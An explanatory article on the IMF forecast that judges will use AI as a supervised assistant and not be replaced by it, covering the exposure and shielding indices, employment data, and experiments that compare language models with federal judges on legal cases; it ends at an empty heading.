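# Why judges and other high-responsibility professions are expected to use AI as a supervised assistant and not be replaced by it

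## What the prediction says and what a judge's work consists of

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of a judge's daily reading, searching and drafting. A group of economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) nevertheless expects judges to remain human and to use AI as an assistant whose work they check. They expect something similar for doctors, lawyers and airline pilots, whose mistakes can also do grave harm to other people. Their forecast depends partly on the technology, but also heavily on a guess about which decisions a society will let a machine make unsupervised.

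The judge example comes from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a January 2024 staff note that gives its authors' views and not the IMF's official position. They rated each occupation on how far AI overlaps with the abilities the job requires, and on how strongly the job's social, ethical and physical setting protects the worker from displacement. Judges score high on both. AI could take on many of their tasks because they work with text, which software has become good at analysing. But "society is currently unlikely to delegate judicial rulings to unsupervised AI", and the authors conclude that AI will probably make judges more productive and not replace them. Clerical workers also do work that AI can do, but they have less protection, so the authors put them at greater risk of losing their jobs.

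The word "currently" limits the prediction. Cazzaniga and colleagues expect the protection to change over time, and faster in some countries than in others, as AI becomes more accurate and produces fewer hallucinations (fluent but false output, such as a citation to a nonexistent case). They also expect it to depend on people's preferences and the available alternatives. They suggest that AI-backed medical consultations may look attractive in a poor country with few trained doctors. They do not extend the example to courts, but a country where a land dispute waits ten years for a hearing would seem to be in a similar position. They do not claim to know how public opinion will change. It could make unsupervised AI acceptable in more settings or lead governments to ban it, and their framework leaves out both possibilities.

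Some of the same economists have since made a stronger claim. Four months later, Pizzinelli and Tavares (2024) wrote in *What the AI revolution means for jobs, productivity and global prosperity* that societies were "very unlikely" to let unsupervised algorithms make final judicial decisions "in the foreseeable future". An IMF presentation from November 2024 describes judges as "shielded by societal norms and laws". Pizzinelli and Tavares offer no new evidence about courts to support their stronger wording, so the January version, which includes the word "currently", is the one to test.

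The forecast also doesn't cover how many judges there will be. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that higher productivity may reduce demand for some of the jobs they class as protected. If AI halves the time a judge spends on each case and the number of cases stays the same, a court needs about half as many judges, even though judges still make every ruling.

### The terms

An occupation's *exposure* is how far the abilities or tasks it requires overlap with what AI can do. Reading the pleadings, the written claims and replies that open a lawsuit, is part of a judge's exposure because AI can do some of it. In *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, the working paper behind the staff note's method, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) stress that exposure does not show whether AI will help workers or replace them. They put lawyers and telemarketers at a similar level of exposure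 but expect quite different futures for them.

The economists attribute the difference to *shielding*, the social, ethical, legal and physical features of a job that make AI less likely to replace it. They call their measure of shielding potential complementarity, write it as θ, and score it from survey data on working conditions and training. Sentencing is the plainest example in a court. A wrong sentence can deprive someone of years of liberty, and the economists think consequences that serious may lead societies to insist that a human decide.

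Where exposure and shielding are both high, Pizzinelli and Tavares expect *complementary use*, in which AI makes a worker more productive while the worker keeps the job and still makes the decisions. Their example is a judge who uses software to search large volumes of documents for relevant precedents and inconsistencies, so that cases move faster.

Complementary use is an economic outcome that depends on how a court sets up the system. A *supervised assistant* is an AI system whose output a qualified person reviews before it takes effect. That person can reject the output and is responsible for it. Abu Dhabi's judicial department began operating the first phase of such a platform in September 2026 to support judicial and legal decisions under supervision, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«قضاء أبوظبي» تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026).

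*Unsupervised AI* is a system whose output takes effect without a person deciding on the individual case. The same department has plans that come close to this. According to Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026), it has reviewed projects to process court and enforcement requests automatically and to cancel restrictions on an enforcement file once the debtor pays. Few people would call lifting a restriction after payment a judicial ruling, since the system only has to establish that the money arrived, but it still changes a person's legal position, possibly without any official having looked at the file. A court system can evidently want supervised AI for some tasks and unsupervised AI for others, so the occupation "judge" is too broad a category to show where AI might take over.

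### A civil case from filing to order

*Judges, Magistrate Judges, and Magistrates*, from the US government's O*NET occupational database, gives a finer breakdown, listing 21 tasks and scoring the importance of each out of 100. Reading pleadings and motions, writing decisions, ruling on what evidence to admit, and presiding over hearings all score 90. Because these tasks score the same, the scores don't separate what a machine could draft from what only a court can do. That difference is easier to see by following a single case.

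Suppose a builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid $40,000 bill, and the homeowner replies that the new roof leaks. In the table, "public authority" means the power to change the parties' legal position whether or not they agree. The entries are rough judgments about ordinary civil procedure, and O*NET has no comparable data.

| Step | In the builder's case | Text work that current AI can do | Public authority |
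|---|---|---|---|
| Managing the file | Sorting claim, reply, invoices and photographs; setting dates | Sorting, summarising, proposing dates | Some: a deadline binds both sides |
| Research | Finding the statute and earlier cases on defective work | Nearly all of it, with checking | None |
| Hearing the parties | Listening to both sides and their witnesses; ruling on evidence | Transcripts and summaries only | Yes |
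| Finding facts | Deciding whether the roof leaked, and why | Comparing testimony with documents | Yes |
| Applying law | Deciding whether such a leak excuses non-payment | A proposed analysis | Yes, once the judge adopts it |
| Choosing the outcome | Awarding all, part or none of the money | A proposed figure | Yes |
| Writing reasons | Explaining the result to the loser and to any higher court | A full draft | Disputed |
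| Issuing the order | Signing the judgment | Very little to write | Yes |

Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and generate text, now handle much professional desk work. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the leading agent scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. In November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% on a much harder test with law among its eleven domains. The first result covers corporate law rather than judging, and the second deliberately excludes government work, so both are relevant to the research and drafting in the table but hardly at all to the rest of it.

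Several steps are hard to classify because they have entries in both of the right-hand columns. AI could in principle do all the text work in such a step without exercising any of the authority. For example, a model can write that the roof leaked because the builder laid the tiles badly, as could a law student or a neighbour, but the sentence would have no legal effect. When a judge writes it after hearing both sides, the builder has to pay.

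Issuing the order is the extreme case, because it takes almost no writing but the builder's claim can't be settled without it. Drafting an order can be separated from issuing it. In a case described in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026), a court held that judicial immunity, which protects judges from lawsuits over their rulings, covered a judge who had allegedly relied wholly on AI in an order.

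It is less clear whether judges can leave the writing of reasons to software. If the reasons only report a decision the judge has already made, software could draft them, as law clerks do. But writing may also be part of deciding, because a judge who cannot make the explanation work sometimes discovers that the outcome was wrong. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira asks whether the duty to give reasons sets a structural limit on AI in courts, past which the ruling becomes a different kind of legal act. If it does, a court that lets software write its reasons has also delegated some of the judging.

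*The IMF's AI and jobs report*, a Good Men Project commentary on the staff note, calls the note's picture of judges as people who work with texts "a large misunderstanding of what judges actually do". O*NET data partly supports this objection, since 89% of respondents had face-to-face discussions every day and 78% dealt with conflict every day. If judging is less textual than the economists assume, judges are less exposed to AI, and their safety from replacement has little to do with shielding. They would also gain less from an AI assistant.

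Not every ruling is grave, either. When O*NET asked how serious the result of a mistake that was not easily correctable would usually be, 67% of respondents chose "extremely serious" or "very serious", and 19% chose "not serious at all". If the seriousness of errors protects judges from being replaced, it presumably protects them more in murder sentencing than in the builder's $40,000 case.

The economists expect society not to let unsupervised AI make rulings, but their forecast sets no minimum for how much of a judge's other work the judge does personally. Abu Dhabi designed its platform to assist magistrates throughout proceedings, under human supervision, according to Le Matin's *Les Émirats lancent la première plateforme judiciaire d'intelligence artificielle au monde* (2026). A judge could accept such a tool's summary of the file, research, analysis and draft, then sign the order, and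 the prediction would still be correct.

### Cannot, should not, will not

The claim that AI will not replace judges can mean that it cannot do the work, that it should not make the decisions, or that courts and legislatures will not let it make them. People often don't distinguish between these meanings. Justice N V Anjaria of India's Supreme Court told a conference in September 2026 that AI "cannot be the decision-maker", as Prokerala's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026) reports. In context, this is mostly a view about AI's role rather than its ability, since Anjaria also credited AI with finding patterns across hundreds of cases that people might miss, and argued that it must remain an aid. Pemberton's *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (2026), an account of a panel of three judges for the legal-software company Everlaw,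 is more exact in saying that there are responsibilities no judge "should ever delegate".

The difference matters because the two claims need different evidence. Researchers can test whether AI can do the work by giving a model and some judges the same cases and comparing the results, but those results can't settle whether AI should make the decision. A model might match the judges on every case and still leave the losing party with nobody who has to explain the ruling or bear the consequences of a mistake. A poor result would be a reason to withhold the decision from AI for now, but that reason would no longer apply once a better model was available.

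Test results also do not determine what courts will do. Pizzinelli and Tavares point out that AI's ability to perform a task does not mean that anyone will use it for that task. People may also use AI without proof that it performs as well as a professional. For example, patients who cannot reach a doctor may accept an AI consultation because the alternative is no consultation.

Moral arguments are also a poor way to predict what courts will do. Courts with tight budgets may adopt automated judgments even if the moral case against them is sound. If courts do refuse to use AI, that does not prove they are right, because they may be acting out of habit or to protect their profession's work.

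Pizzinelli and colleagues at the IMF predict what societies will do, largely from views about what societies think they should do. They had data on working conditions and training. They used their own judgment to choose the conditions, such as the consequences of error, that would plausibly make a society want a human to decide, and they assumed that the society would act on that preference. Their inference is reasonable, but it needs to be checked against what legislatures and courts have done.

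The forecast also rests partly on doubts about AI's capability. Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that as AI becomes more precise and trusted, it may become more likely to replace people even in high-responsibility jobs, and that their measure could then apply less well. Doubts about accuracy are therefore part of what protects these jobs, and they weaken as the models improve. Objections about who must answer for a ruling do not depend on accuracy in the same way and would remain even if a model were perfectly accurate.

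## How economists measure which jobs are shielded

The IMF economists class judges as exposed but protected, based on one score for exposure and another for shielding. They took the exposure score from earlier research and built the shielding score themselves. Both scores use O*NET data and are simple enough to calculate by hand. For a judge, the seriousness of a wrong ruling makes very little difference to the result, even though it is the usual reason for expecting a human to keep the decision.

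### The exposure index

Felten, Raj and Seamans published the exposure index in 2021 and called it AI Occupational Exposure, or AIOE. They compared ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, with 52 human abilities that O*NET tracks, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. They had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, rate how closely each use relates to each ability, according to the International Labour Organization's research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026). Pizzinelli and colleagues give the example of oral comprehension, which scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. An ability's ten ratings add up to its exposure, A.

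An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, with more weight on the abilities that matter most in the job:

AIOE = Σ (A × L × I) ÷ Σ (L × I)

L is how prevalent an ability is in the occupation, I is how important it is there, and the sums run over all 52 abilities. Suppose a job needs only two abilities, reading (exposure 8) and a steady hand (exposure 4). The job scores (3 × 8 + 4) ÷ 4 = 7 if reading carries three times the weight of the steady hand, and 5 if the weights are reversed. Statistics Canada's *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada* (2024) applies the IMF method to Canadian jobs and reports scores from about 5 to 7, with a median of 6.

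Jobs that need similar abilities get similar scores, whatever workers do with those abilities. The ILO brief adds that crowd ratings may oversimplify what a job requires, and that an index of current AI capabilities may understate what later systems will do. The index dates from 2021, before chatbots became popular. In 2023, Felten, Raj and Seamans made another version that gives more weight to language models. Statistics Canada notes that the new scores track the original ones closely, so the ranking of occupations evidently doesn't depend much on which kind of AI the index emphasises.

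### The shielding score

O*NET asks workers about 57 features of their working conditions, which it calls work contexts. Pizzinelli and colleagues picked the 11 they considered most relevant to whether AI would replace people or work under their supervision. They added O*NET's "job zone", which sorts occupations into five groups by how much education, training and experience they require.

They then grouped these twelve items into six components. Each work context has a score out of 100. They reversed the automation score, so that less automated jobs score higher, and multiplied the job zone by 20 to put it on a similar scale. They averaged the items within each component, averaged the six components, and divided by 100 to get θ, the measure of shielding.

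| Component | Items | Share of θ per item | Judges (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions; public speaking | 1/12 | 0.89 |
| Responsibility | Other workers' results; others' health and safety | 1/12 | 0.55 |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work; closeness to other people | 1/12 | 0.31 |
| Criticality | Consequence of error; freedom to decide; frequency of decisions | 1/18 | 0.87 |
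| Routine | Degree of automation (reversed); freedom to set one's own tasks | 1/12 | 0.83 |
| Skills | Job zone | 1/6 | 1.00 |

The last column applies the method to judges' answers in O*NET's current survey and to the top job zone, where O*NET places judges. The six figures average about 0.74. This average is a reconstruction, not a score that Pizzinelli and colleagues published. They used an earlier edition of the data, and O*NET doesn't display the least common answers, so the true figure could be a couple of hundredths higher or lower.

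Either way, judges rank near the top. In the working paper, θ ranges from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, who operate on the mouth, jaw and face. The median is 0.58.

To combine the two scores, Pizzinelli and colleagues reduce an occupation's exposure according to how far its shielding exceeds the minimum:

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θmin))

The C stands for "complementarity-adjusted", and a higher result means a greater risk of replacement. Suppose four occupations each have an exposure of 1. The result for the least shielded one is 1, because θ − θmin is zero. For an occupation with median shielding, the result is 1 − (0.58 − 0.31) = 0.73. For judges, whose θ is 0.74, it is 0.57. For the most shielded occupation, it is 1 − (0.78 − 0.31) = 0.53, which is still more than half of its exposure.

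The formula can make a job appear to be at greater risk than one in which AI can do more of the work. On the Canadian scale, the most exposed occupation scores only 1.4 times as high as the least exposed, while the shielding term can change a score by a factor of almost 1.9. For example, a job with an exposure of 5 and minimal shielding gets a C-AIOE of 5, while a job with an exposure of 7 and a judge's shielding gets 4.

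Cazzaniga and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using categories. They call an occupation highly exposed if its AIOE is above the median, then divide the highly exposed occupations by whether θ is above its own median. All other occupations form a single low-exposure group. In advanced economies, 27% of workers, including judges, are in jobs with high exposure and high shielding, and 33% are in jobs with high exposure and low shielding. The categories are relative because the cutoffs are medians, so half of all occupations would count as highly exposed even if AI could do almost nothing or almost everything.

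Two IMF papers classify surgeons differently. The 2023 working paper puts them in the low-exposure group, where shielding hardly matters because AI can do so little of the job. The 2024 staff note lists them with lawyers and judges as highly exposed. The occupational codes may explain the difference, since the working paper plots detailed US job titles and the note uses international categories, which can group surgeons with doctors who do more desk work.

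### What the score takes for granted

The IMF says judges are safe because society won't hand grave decisions to a machine. But only one of the twelve items in θ measures how serious a mistake would be, and it makes up one eighteenth of the score. Judges' answers to that question average about 66 out of 100. If they had all answered that mistakes were not serious at all, their θ would fall from 0.74 to 0.70, still far above the median. If judges always worked outdoors, their θ would rise by about 0.08, because outdoor work has more weight in the score than the consequences of error.

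Pizzinelli and colleagues include the responsibility component because they think accountability and ethical decisions call for human oversight, but its O*NET questions come under a heading about responsibility for other workers. One covers how far the worker is responsible for colleagues' results, and the other, in the current survey, covers the health and safety of other workers. Neither covers a judge's responsibility to the defendant, which is why judges score only 0.55. A question about responsibility to the public would probably put them near the maximum and raise their θ to about 0.8, above that of surgeons. The component therefore makes judges look less protected than the economists' own reasoning implies.

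It is also unclear what θ measures once its components are added together. Criticality reflects a guess about what societies will allow. Physical conditions are included because a machine that works outdoors needs expensive robotics as well as AI. Training is included because professions with long training have more room to teach people to use AI, though Pizzinelli and colleagues admit that this applies mainly to future workers. A firefighter's protection would weaken if robots got better and cheaper, while a judge's would weaken if legislatures or the public changed their minds. Both jobs could have the same θ, so the score cannot distinguish between technical and social limits on AI.

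Pizzinelli and colleagues chose the contexts by their own judgment. They also gave the six components equal weight because so little is known about how AI will spread. Statistics Canada calls the resulting index subjective. The score can still be useful, but a judge's high θ isn't evidence that society is reluctant to delegate, because that reluctance was assumed in constructing θ. The survey behind the score covers judges' working days, not whether citizens or legislators would accept a ruling from software.

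The score was tested to see whether it depends too heavily on any one of its six components. Some components tend to rise together, such as training and communication, with a correlation of 0.60 (where 1 would be a perfect match). Others tend to move in opposite directions, such as training and physical conditions, at −0.35. In a search for a smaller set of underlying factors, the two strongest explained only about 65% of the variation, so the six components do not all measure the same thing.

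Pizzinelli and colleagues also dropped each component in turn. With all six, more exposed jobs are slightly better shielded on average (a correlation of 0.17), but without the training component they are less shielded (−0.21). The researchers conclude that no single component drives the results, and report that only professionals would move much in the ranking of broad occupational groups if training were left out. Judges are professionals, but their other five components still average about 0.69, so their ranking probably doesn't depend on training alone, though the rankings of many other professionals may.

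These tests show that the ingredients differ from one another. Finding out whether any of them predicts what a court or hospital will do requires studying courts and hospitals.

One further exercise comes closer to the question of what society will accept. Pizzinelli and colleagues add a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − w × (θ − θmin))

Shielding has its full effect at w = 1 and none at w = 0. The economists suggest that w could start high, while people are cautious and the technology has gaps, and fall as these obstacles shrink. For a judge with an exposure of 1, lowering w from 1 to 0.5 raises adjusted exposure from 0.57 to about 0.79, which is higher than the median occupation's 0.73 under full shielding. The economists use this exercise to compare countries and find that a larger gap in exposure remains between rich and emerging economies.

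They set w to 0.5 as an illustration and did not estimate it for any country, although most of the forecast about judges depends on it. The same w also applies to every occupation, so it can't describe a country that accepts AI diagnosis but refuses AI sentencing. The categories don't depend on w, so judges would remain in the group with high exposure and high shielding even if a society lost all its reluctance about AI.

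### Other ways to measure the same thing

*Follow the money* (Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues, 2024) scores occupations using the AI startups that investors fund. The researchers paired almost 1,000 startups funded by Y Combinator, a US investor in young technology companies, with O*NET's short descriptions of more than 1,000 occupations. For each pairing, they used a language model to assess whether the startup's product could replace at least one of the job's essential tasks. An occupation's score is the number of startups whose products could do so, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

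Judges and surgeons score low on the startup index. Lawyers and database administrators have almost the same AIOE, above 6.1, but database administrators score about 0.8 on the startup index and lawyers about 0.05. Fenoaltea and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to ethics and the consequences of mistakes.

That explanation is plausible, but startups could also be avoiding judges because the market is small and hard to sell to. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Judges and Hearing Officers* counts about 25,300 judges and magistrates in the United States, working for state and local governments. Market size can't explain lawyers' low score, though, so the stakes of legal work may well be part of the reason.

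The score also depends on how the job descriptions are worded. O*NET's summary for judges begins with arbitrating, advising and adjudicating, so a company that sells legal research to courts might not count toward the judges' score at all. A low score means that few of these startups were trying to do the judging in 2024. It does not measure how many were building assistants, so a low score is what one would expect if the IMF forecast were right.

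The startup data also give some outside support for including job zone in θ. Among occupations with high AIOE, those in the top job zone, which require the most training, tend to attract fewer startups. Long training seems to go with less effort to replace people, but the data can't show whether that is because trained workers adapt well, as the IMF economists suppose, or because their mistakes have serious consequences.

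In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) present a newer measure that tries to separate AI's ability from risk. They broke 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities and had four language models score each activity twice, once for whether AI could do it alone and once for the harm if it failed. An activity that risks serious litigation can score at most 0.3 for automation, and one that risks injury or death scores zero. Data scientists score about 0.70, among the most exposed occupations, while high-stakes caring jobs appear very safe from automation.

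The results could hardly look different, because Gao and Huang wrote the caps into the formula. They checked the risk scores with 31 experts. On the activities where the four models' scores differed most, the experts from management, law and related fields gave an average risk of 2.86 out of 5, compared with 2.51 for the models. People who may have to answer for a failure seem to rate its risk higher. But the caps themselves, 0.3 and zero, are still assumptions. The scale also fits judges badly, because a wrongful prison sentence causes no physical injury in the ordinary sense, and judicial immunity largely protects the judge who imposed it from lawsuits.

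Older measures disagree about whether low-paid or well-paid workers are more exposed. The ILO brief compares several of them with wages. Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates of automation risk have a correlation of −0.56 with pay, so low-paid workers look most at risk. An early version of the Felten index has a correlation of 0.54, so well-paid workers look most exposed. Frey and Osborne relied on experts who assumed that most creative, social and non-routine mental work would stay out of AI's reach, but language models have since brought much of that work within reach. Any shielding score that relies on present-day intuitions about what machines can't do, as the communication component of θ partly does, could turn out to be wrong in the same way.

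The main warning in the ILO study is that exposure measures describe what AI could do to the tasks people have now. They don't cover whether automation would be profitable, how employers would reorganise the work, or whether cheaper services would attract more customers. Answering those questions requires employment data.

### What has happened to jobs and pay

If θ is a valid measure of shielding, exposed jobs with high shielding should be doing better than those without it. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the IMF by tracking employment in local US labour markets after employers began asking for AI skills in job advertisements. It compared regions where this demand was stronger with those where it was weaker.

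In exposed jobs with little shielding, each additional percentage point in the share of advertisements asking for AI skills was associated with 6.3% lower employment after five years. That share rose by 0.57 points in these occupations, so the predicted employment loss is about 3.6%. There was no significant effect in exposed jobs with high shielding. An earlier IMF analysis of US vacancies from 2019 to 2023 similarly found that where more firms had adopted AI, vacancies grew more slowly for the less shielded jobs than for the shielded ones.

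This is the best evidence so far that θ sorts jobs in a useful way, and it is stronger because the economists fixed the score before they ran the test. But it doesn't directly test the claim about judges, who are a tiny part of a shielded group that also includes managers, teachers and engineers. "No significant effect" could mean that there were no losses, or that they were too small to detect in noisy data. Employment in low-exposure jobs was also 4% to 5% lower in the first and third years, which AI should not have caused directly. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that losses elsewhere spilled over. And because θ has six components, the result can't show whether society's caution or long training protected the shielded workers.

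Pay has changed less than employment. Jaumotte and colleagues find no significant overall effect on wages, but they do find a modest fall in the less shielded jobs two to three years after AI skills arrive. Job advertisements that ask for AI skills offer about 2% more pay in the United States and nearly 8% more in Britain. Cazzaniga and colleagues expect that wages may rise with productivity in jobs where people supervise AI. But governments set judges' pay, so a judge who closes more cases with AI won't automatically earn more.

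The sharpest losses are among people starting out. Jaumotte and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% in relative terms after the release of ChatGPT. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. θ can't capture this difference because everyone in an occupation gets the same score. An occupation could be well shielded on average and still stop hiring beginners.

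In courts, people in separate occupations do much of the junior work. Law clerks research and draft for judges, and paralegals organise files, do research and draft documents for lawyers. In the builder's lawsuit over the leaking roof, an AI system that finds the earlier cases on defective work and drafts the reasons makes the judge more productive by doing what a clerk would have done. The economists would record the judge as complemented by AI, and any loss to the clerk under a different job title.

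The Canadian data are consistent with weaker protection for legal support staff, though the occupational categories are crude and include many people who never work on a lawsuit. Statistics Canada puts 76% of employees in professional law, social, community and government occupations in the group with high exposure and high shielding. For support occupations in law and social services, the figure is 34%, with another 32% in high-exposure jobs with little shielding and the rest in low-exposure jobs.

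If courts do need fewer clerks, the change may be hard to see. Clerkships typically last a year or two, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so a court can cut back by hiring fewer graduates the next year without dismissing anyone. Graduates learn legal work in clerkships, so these cuts would also hurt the supply of experienced lawyers and judges later.

### Why a shielded job can still shrink

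If AI helps judges work faster, courts may need fewer of them, as the IMF economists acknowledge, but how many fewer depends on the caseload. Suppose a court has 100 judges who each close 400 cases a year, and 40,000 new cases arrive annually. If AI assistance lets each judge close 500, then 80 judges can keep up. The court would need all 100 only if the number of new cases rose by 25%, the same increase as in output per judge.

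Jaumotte and colleagues use judges and lawyers as their example of how AI could raise productivity without reducing employment, because people may use more legal services if they become cheaper. A builder who would once have written off a $4,000 debt might sue if software can prepare the claim for a few dollars. How many people would do this is an open question, and the answer will differ between small debts and murder trials, since the number of murders doesn't depend on how much a trial costs.

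Many courts also have a backlog. Suppose a court with 100 judges has 60,000 old cases waiting and receives 40,000 new ones a year. If it keeps all 100 judges and each closes 500 cases a year, it closes 50,000 a year and clears the backlog in six years. It then has 20 more judges than it needs. Shorter waits may also attract people who had given up on going to court, which would keep the judges busy for longer. A backlog can therefore delay job losses for years, but it won't prevent them unless the number of new cases also keeps growing.

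Governments decide how many judges there are, and their budgets don't closely follow the number of cases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of US judges and magistrates will rise from 25,300 in 2025 to 26,000 in 2035, an increase of 3%, the same as for all occupations. It expects no change in the number of administrative law judges and hearing officers, who decide matters such as workers' compensation claims and currently number 17,400. It attributes these projections to steady demand for trials and tight public budgets, and doesn't mention AI.

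The Bureau also expects about 1,300 openings a year across both groups, or about 3% of the workforce, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. If AI makes judges faster, a government that wanted fewer of them could leave some of those posts empty without dismissing anyone.

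## How accurately AI decides legal cases

If AI decided cases badly, courts would have a reason to keep judges in charge for now, but only if the judges corrected more mistakes than they added. Suppose an AI system decides 95 of every 100 cases correctly, and a judge who reviews its rulings reverses 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The judge would correct 3 mistakes and introduce nearly 5 new ones, so the court would be slightly more accurate without the review.

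The most useful evidence compares AI with judges on the same case. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have made this comparison twice, using materials that other researchers had already tested on US federal judges.

### A war-crimes appeal

The first case comes from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), in which 31 federal judges had up to an hour to decide an appeal modelled on a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior military figure of aiding and abetting war crimes by supporting the forces that committed them. The main issue was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help toward the crimes.

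Spamann and Klöhn created four versions of the case by varying the precedent and the defendant (a 2 × 2 design). Some judges received an earlier decision of the tribunal that required no such proof and so supported the conviction, while the others received one that required it and so supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the war's violence and later worked for reconciliation, or an unrepentant Serb who had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The researchers treated his character as legally irrelevant. They later gave the same case to 91 law students, as they report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024).

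In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran each version of the case 25 times on GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
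| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The precedent affected the decisions of both GPT-4o and the students. GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when it didn't, and whether the defendant was sympathetic made no significant difference. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant 93% of the time and that of the sympathetic defendant 56% of the time.

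Each version had only about eight judges, so a single vote changes one of the judges' percentages by roughly 12 points. That may explain why judges were harder on the sympathetic defendant when the precedent was on his side, which is the strangest result in the table.

No one can say with much confidence whether any of these rulings was right or wrong. The precedent was persuasive but not binding, so the judges could reject it. The tribunal's own appeal judges had disagreed about the same issue. In 2013 they overturned the real defendant's conviction because prosecutors had not proved specific direction, and in 2014 they held in another case that this proof was unnecessary. The experiment shows what influenced each group's decisions, which is not quite the same as how accurate they were.

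Posner and Saran's comparison of GPT-4o with 31 judges offers some evidence about how carefully each decides cases. All had to explain their decisions in a paragraph. Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, which GPT-4o never did. But when Posner and Saran later repeated GPT-4o's 100 runs with the same settings, 24 of the outcomes changed. GPT-4o also had to work from summaries of the trial judgments, which averaged about 164,000 words and exceeded its input limit.

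Other models also behaved more like the students in 12 of the 14 further runs. Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1, which in one of them tended to do the opposite of what the precedent supported. Some newer models that could read the full documents responded to sympathy, but not consistently. Gemini 3 Pro did not, and its results were much further from the judges' than GPT-4o's.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it still treated the two defendants much the same, but the precedent no longer had a clear effect on its decisions. They then told it to reason as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and sometimes should look beyond the formal rules. It still upheld the sympathetic man's conviction every time, and gave policy arguments for the rule it was already following.

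### A car accident

The second experiment used a more ordinary dispute with a designated correct answer. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide only which state's law applied in an accident case. A woman was severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap.

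Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. A Wyoming court follows the rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. A South Dakota court follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. In every version, the friends lived in one of the two states and crashed in the other, so the two courts should reach opposite answers. The researchers also varied which friend was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

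In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5, again 25 times per version. GPT-5 chose the designated law in all 200 runs, while the judges, who had taken part in 2017 and 2018, chose it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

The judges' 52% accuracy mostly reflects the cases under South Dakota's standard. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of 13 judges (77%) were correct. Under South Dakota's standard, 22 of 48 (46%) were correct, but Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one right answer. It tells a court to consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties lived, and where their relationship was centred. Posner and Saran also read the legal materials as leaving room for a court's view of which state has the better law. A judge who weighed all this and chose the law of the place of the accident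 wasn't necessarily wrong.

But many of the judges weren't exercising that freedom. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions marked wrong, the judge wrote that the friends lived in different states. The driver moved only after the accident, and the legal test is where the friends lived when it happened. Counting those 14 decisions as mistakes and the other 12 as legitimate raises the judges' overall score to about 72%, still well below GPT-5's.

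GPT-5's perfect score is strong evidence that it could handle this dispute, but it doesn't provide an error rate for legal work in general. Running one model 200 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than polling 200 judges. The eight versions of the dispute also contain only four distinct legal problems, because sympathy is legally irrelevant here.

The judges had no clerks or colleagues to consult and less time than usual. Their poor result isn't unique. Holste and Spamann (2023) reviewed such research in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* and found few direct tests of how much the law influences judges, and the measured effect was "puzzlingly weak".

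Scores for other models in the accident case varied widely:

| Model | Decisions matching the designated law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it always applied the law of the friends' home state. A court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors. In 12 of its 21 wrong decisions, GPT-4o made the same mistake as the judges about where the friends lived.

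### Whether following the rule is the right test

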